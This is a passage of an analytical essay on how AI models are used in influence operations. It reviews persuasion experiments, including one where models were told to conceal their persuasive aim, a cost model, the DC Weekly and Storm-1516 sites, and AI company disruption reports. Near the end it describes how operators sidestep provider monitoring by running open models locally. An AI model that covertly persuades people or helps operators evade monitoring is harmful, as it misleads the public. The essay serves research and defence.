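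Chen and colleagues counted how many people expressed support, which is close to percent agreement. Their effect of 20.3 points is much closer to the effects in the propaganda study than the 6-point effect from the experiment with 24 models. Immigration is a familiar subject, so the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap.

It is less clear that the chatbots won because they were AI. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, far more than a person can say in a minute, so the experiment compares a long text conversation with a short video as well as AI with people. The format could account for the chatbots' entire lead of about 50 percent, since conversation added almost exactly that much over a static message from the same model in the UK experiments.

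The chatbots had a larger lead on raising the minimum wage, 13.6 points against 5.9 for the human video. But a technical fault had left that video blank, so the 5.9 comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, gives only weak support to their conclusion that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. On the minimum wage, the new Claude model scored 0.8 points higher than its predecessor and the new GPT model 2.8 points higher, while the new Gemini model scored 0.5 points lower. Both experiments included Grok 4, which scored 2 points lower in the second. The chatbots in the first experiment all argued against a higher minimum wage, while those in the second argued against whatever each person believed, so changes of this size may have little to do with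 the models.

### From agreement to action

The effects so far are on people's stated opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured actions. They had AI models talk with 14,779 UK adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform, and told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

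People in the first experiment were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The second experiment tested eight persuasion strategies and found an average increase of 19.7 points. The most effective strategy, which allowed the model to use any combination of the other seven, produced an increase of 23.7 points.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). These figures are very imprecise because there are so few points to compare. Even a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with the data from the first experiment.

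Other results strengthen the evidence that changing attitudes and getting signatures are separate effects. Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

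Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort. They also tested only conversations, so the pattern may differ for articles. Even so, their results are a reason to be cautious about a study that measured only agreement. A rise of 19 or 23 points in agreement with a claim about Syria cannot show how many readers would share the article, join a protest or vote differently. GPT-3 might not match the original propaganda as closely on such actions, and a propagandist who chose the article with the highest agreement score might not get the most people to act.

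Percent agreement is a suitable measure if the propagandist only wants people to believe the claim. But if the aim is to mobilise sympathisers, it misses the most important group. About a quarter of the control group already agreed with the claims, and an article that moved them to act would not have raised percent agreement.

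## What is known from real influence operations

Goldstein and colleagues argued that propagandists could use language models to write cheap, fluent and varied articles that are harder to detect, and could spend the savings on fake accounts and on news sites that hide their links to a state.

Goldstein and colleagues' survey tested none of this. Evidence from real operations shows that propagandists use AI in several of these ways, but there is much less evidence that AI has brought them more readers, and almost none on whether it has changed anyone's mind.

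### What a usable article costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a model would save a propagandist money on short social media posts. A person who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L per post. With a model, that person only reviews drafts, which is α times as fast as writing. Each draft costs IC to generate, and a share p of the drafts is usable. The cost of each usable post is then

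(w/(αL) + IC) / p

and the model saves money whenever this is less than w/L.

The same formula works for articles. Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour, within the range of $1.41 to $9.53 that Musser took from press reports on Russian operations, and needs an hour per article. Suppose also that a model's draft costs 10 cents to generate and takes ten minutes to review, which adds 83 cents. In the GPT-3 study, 16 of the 18 articles from unedited prompts made the intended claim. If that is enough to make an article usable, each usable one costs (0.83 + 0.10) × 18/16, or $1.05, about a fifth of the writer's $5. The two unusable drafts account for 12 cents of that $1.05. GPT-3 would break even with the writer if 19 percent of its drafts were usable.

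Musser estimated that a language model would save propagandists money if, on average, more than about 25 percent of the posts it wrote were usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing posts by up to 70 percent, saving more than $3 million over ten million posts. Musser also estimated that by December 2021, Iran and Russia had each posted 5 million tweets or slightly more through linked accounts. Each country might therefore have saved around $1.5 million, a small sum for a government. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the text.

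The saving also depends on what the model replaces. Copying an existing article takes perhaps a minute, which costs 8 cents at the same wage. An operation that already copies its articles would pay more for AI text if a person still reviewed every draft, so it would need a reason other than cost to switch.

### DC Weekly

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, but in December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after it adopted AI, analysing 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They had saved a nearly complete record of its posts before it was exposed.

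Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. Sometimes they replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From that day on, the wording was new, but many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. One early article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Notes left in other articles show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and US politicians, or for text that favoured Republicans. They also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

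Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the change. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

The site also seems to have covered a wider range of topics, though the main statistic is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The researchers estimated how much of each article was about each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers describe as almost a doubling. But this measures the mix of topics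 within articles, so a site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero.

The change of sources is better evidence. A model could translate Russian state media and give a mainstream story the desired slant, so the operators no longer depended on a few partisan sites for suitable text. They also published more about crime and guns, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, though taking more stories from Fox News might have been enough to cause the increase.

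Wack and colleagues measured persuasion in almost the same way as Goldstein and colleagues. They tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the website's switch to AI and ten from after it on 880 US adults. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI did not make readers less willing to share the articles.

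The DC Weekly survey is the closest thing to a field test of the GPT-3 result, but its model had an easier task. In the earlier study, GPT-3 was given a sentence or two and wrote the rest of the article. DC Weekly's model rewrote complete articles by professional writers, and its output was compared with text copied from other outlets rather than text written by propagandists. The survey therefore shows that a propagandist can disguise copied material without making it noticeably less persuasive.

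DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe stories of this kind as carefully crafted, and they think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine. They don't indicate that AI wrote the yacht story. DC Weekly is therefore good evidence that AI can fill a fake news site, but we can learn little from the story's spread about how well AI-written articles persuade.

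### Storm-1516's French articles

A later study probably covers the same network. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that publishes largely through CopyCop, a group of websites made to look like news outlets. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 of Storm-1516's French articles, published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles from the mainstream French press.

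The evidence that AI wrote the articles is strong. The researchers found traces of the model's instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. This count is approximate, because they used another model to find the traces and did not check its work against human judgments. One article included the model's checklist of ten instructions, with a note on how it had followed each one. The operators had told it to rewrite a story in French, remove references to other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents and speak well of Putin.

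Nearly 10 percent of these articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 percent of the mainstream articles. This doesn't fit the prediction that AI propaganda would be hard to spot because every article is worded differently. A model can easily vary the wording, but someone still has to ask it to and check the results.

Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had concluded that the operators ran uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines. Icard and colleagues tested this by having several models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model makes fewer changes to text that resembles its own. The Llama models changed the propaganda less than they changed the mainstream articles, but a model from the French company Mistral showed an even larger difference, so the test does not single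 out Llama. If Insikt Group is right, the network has switched from using a model through a company that can ban it to running models that nobody else can monitor.

The study contains no figures on readers and no survey of opinion. All 84 sites have since shut down.

### What AI companies report

Company reports give a little more information about audiences. OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which describes how far a campaign has spread, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform, while a Category 3 campaign is on several and shows some signs of reaching real people. The scale does not measure whether anyone believed the message.

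OpenAI described the four cases below in three 2026 reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. Details of the October cases come from Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

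| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two campaigns from China | Comments and images about data centres and tariffs | 1 | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low 3 | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | Articles and pitches to editors | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, often with little reaction |
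| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Reports to superiors | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response |

In the operation that received the highest rating, Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors, and fake material made with AI was a minority of the work. According to NPR, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news story about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The operatives also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of success.

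The Burke Institute case shows that copying is still attractive. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website associated with its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had written only promotional posts and comments. In *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the Council on Foreign Relations calls the operation's reach modest but its infrastructure substantial.

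The Iranian case is the best evidence for the prediction about fluency. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the operation produce text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which it would have struggled to do a few years ago. Some outlets were easy to get into, since anyone can post in the community section of the progressive US site Daily Kos. But the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. An editor's acceptance is a more realistic test of an article's quality than a survey rating, even if few people read the article.

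But a high rating doesn't have to depend on good writing. In an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI gave a 4 to a Chinese operation that planted articles in Latin American media, and said the operators may have paid for publication.

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among seven kinds of misuse found between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic cautions that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Companies also cannot see what operators do with models they run on their own computers. Company reports are therefore good evidence of how some propagandists use AI, but weak evidence of how common AI propaganda is or how often it works.

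### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

Stafford doubts that it was, and expects the harm from AI to come from false identities, communities and narratives instead. The invented journalists and the fake think tank fit this expectation well. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, similarly told NPR in 2024, in a story carried by LAist, that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a way that seems credible. OpenAI's October findings are consistent with this, since the campaigns that placed false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

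Audience size matters far more than the small gap in persuasiveness between the original propaganda and GPT-3's version. Suppose the experiment's effects held outside the survey, which is a generous assumption. Among 500 readers, the original propaganda would persuade about 115 and GPT-3's version about 96, a difference of 19 people. If the GPT-3 article instead appeared in an outlet where 50,000 people read it, it would persuade about 9,550.

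Goldstein and colleagues have two possible answers. One is that their respondents read a single article on each topic, while a campaign could show people many, and a claim may seem more believable when it appears in five apparently independent places. This is plausible, but the operations above provide no evidence that the same people read several of a campaign's articles.

Their other answer is that a campaign can move money from writing to distribution. This is a better reply to Stafford, because it works even if writing was never what limited campaigns. Musser's figures suggest the amounts would be modest for a state but could matter more to a small contractor. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire.

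Stafford also cites Hugo Mercier, who argues that propaganda mostly helps people express and coordinate around what they already believe, and that there is no good evidence it persuades anyone. The Polish operation fits this view because it exploited an old grievance. But agreement rose in both surveys, which is evidence against Mercier's view, though only for what people said right after reading.

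Josh Goldstein said that the impact of AI propaganda is limited if models write for "news websites that nobody visits", and that people should not assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI (Hanks, 2024, *Study: AI propaganda is dangerously persuasive*).

### Defences

Goldstein and colleagues recommend better ways to detect the fake accounts and websites that deliver propaganda. These methods work whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and they target the part of an operation that seems hardest to replace. But websites may not be very hard to replace, since several sites using DC Weekly's methods appeared within months of its exposure.

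AI companies can also monitor their users. In Musser's model, a 10 percent chance of detection for each output would remove any financial reason to use AI if the propagandist had only one language model to choose from. But when an open model performs 90 percent as well and both are fairly reliable, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the propagandist can switch to the open model. Storm-1516 probably used Llama, as Musser's model would predict.

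Monitoring may be more useful for finding operations than for deterring them. OpenAI's investigation of AI-generated social media posts led it to uncover the whole Burke Institute. Linvill says the Russian operatives' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught.

Labels on AI-generated text look less promising. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed that by only 0.11 points compared with no label.

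The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so a label might remove up to about a sixth of the effect, but the data make a much larger reduction unlikely. Describing the AI as an expert may have made the label less off-putting than a plain one would be. Older people, though, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

Covert propagandists have a reason not to label their own work, so a platform would first have to detect it. The platform could then remove the account or tell readers who was behind it, which is probably more useful than telling them that a machine wrote the text.

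Editors can also check contributors before publication. The Iranian operation depended on outlets accepting work from invented journalists, and a video call or a check of a new contributor's past employers might have stopped some of those articles.
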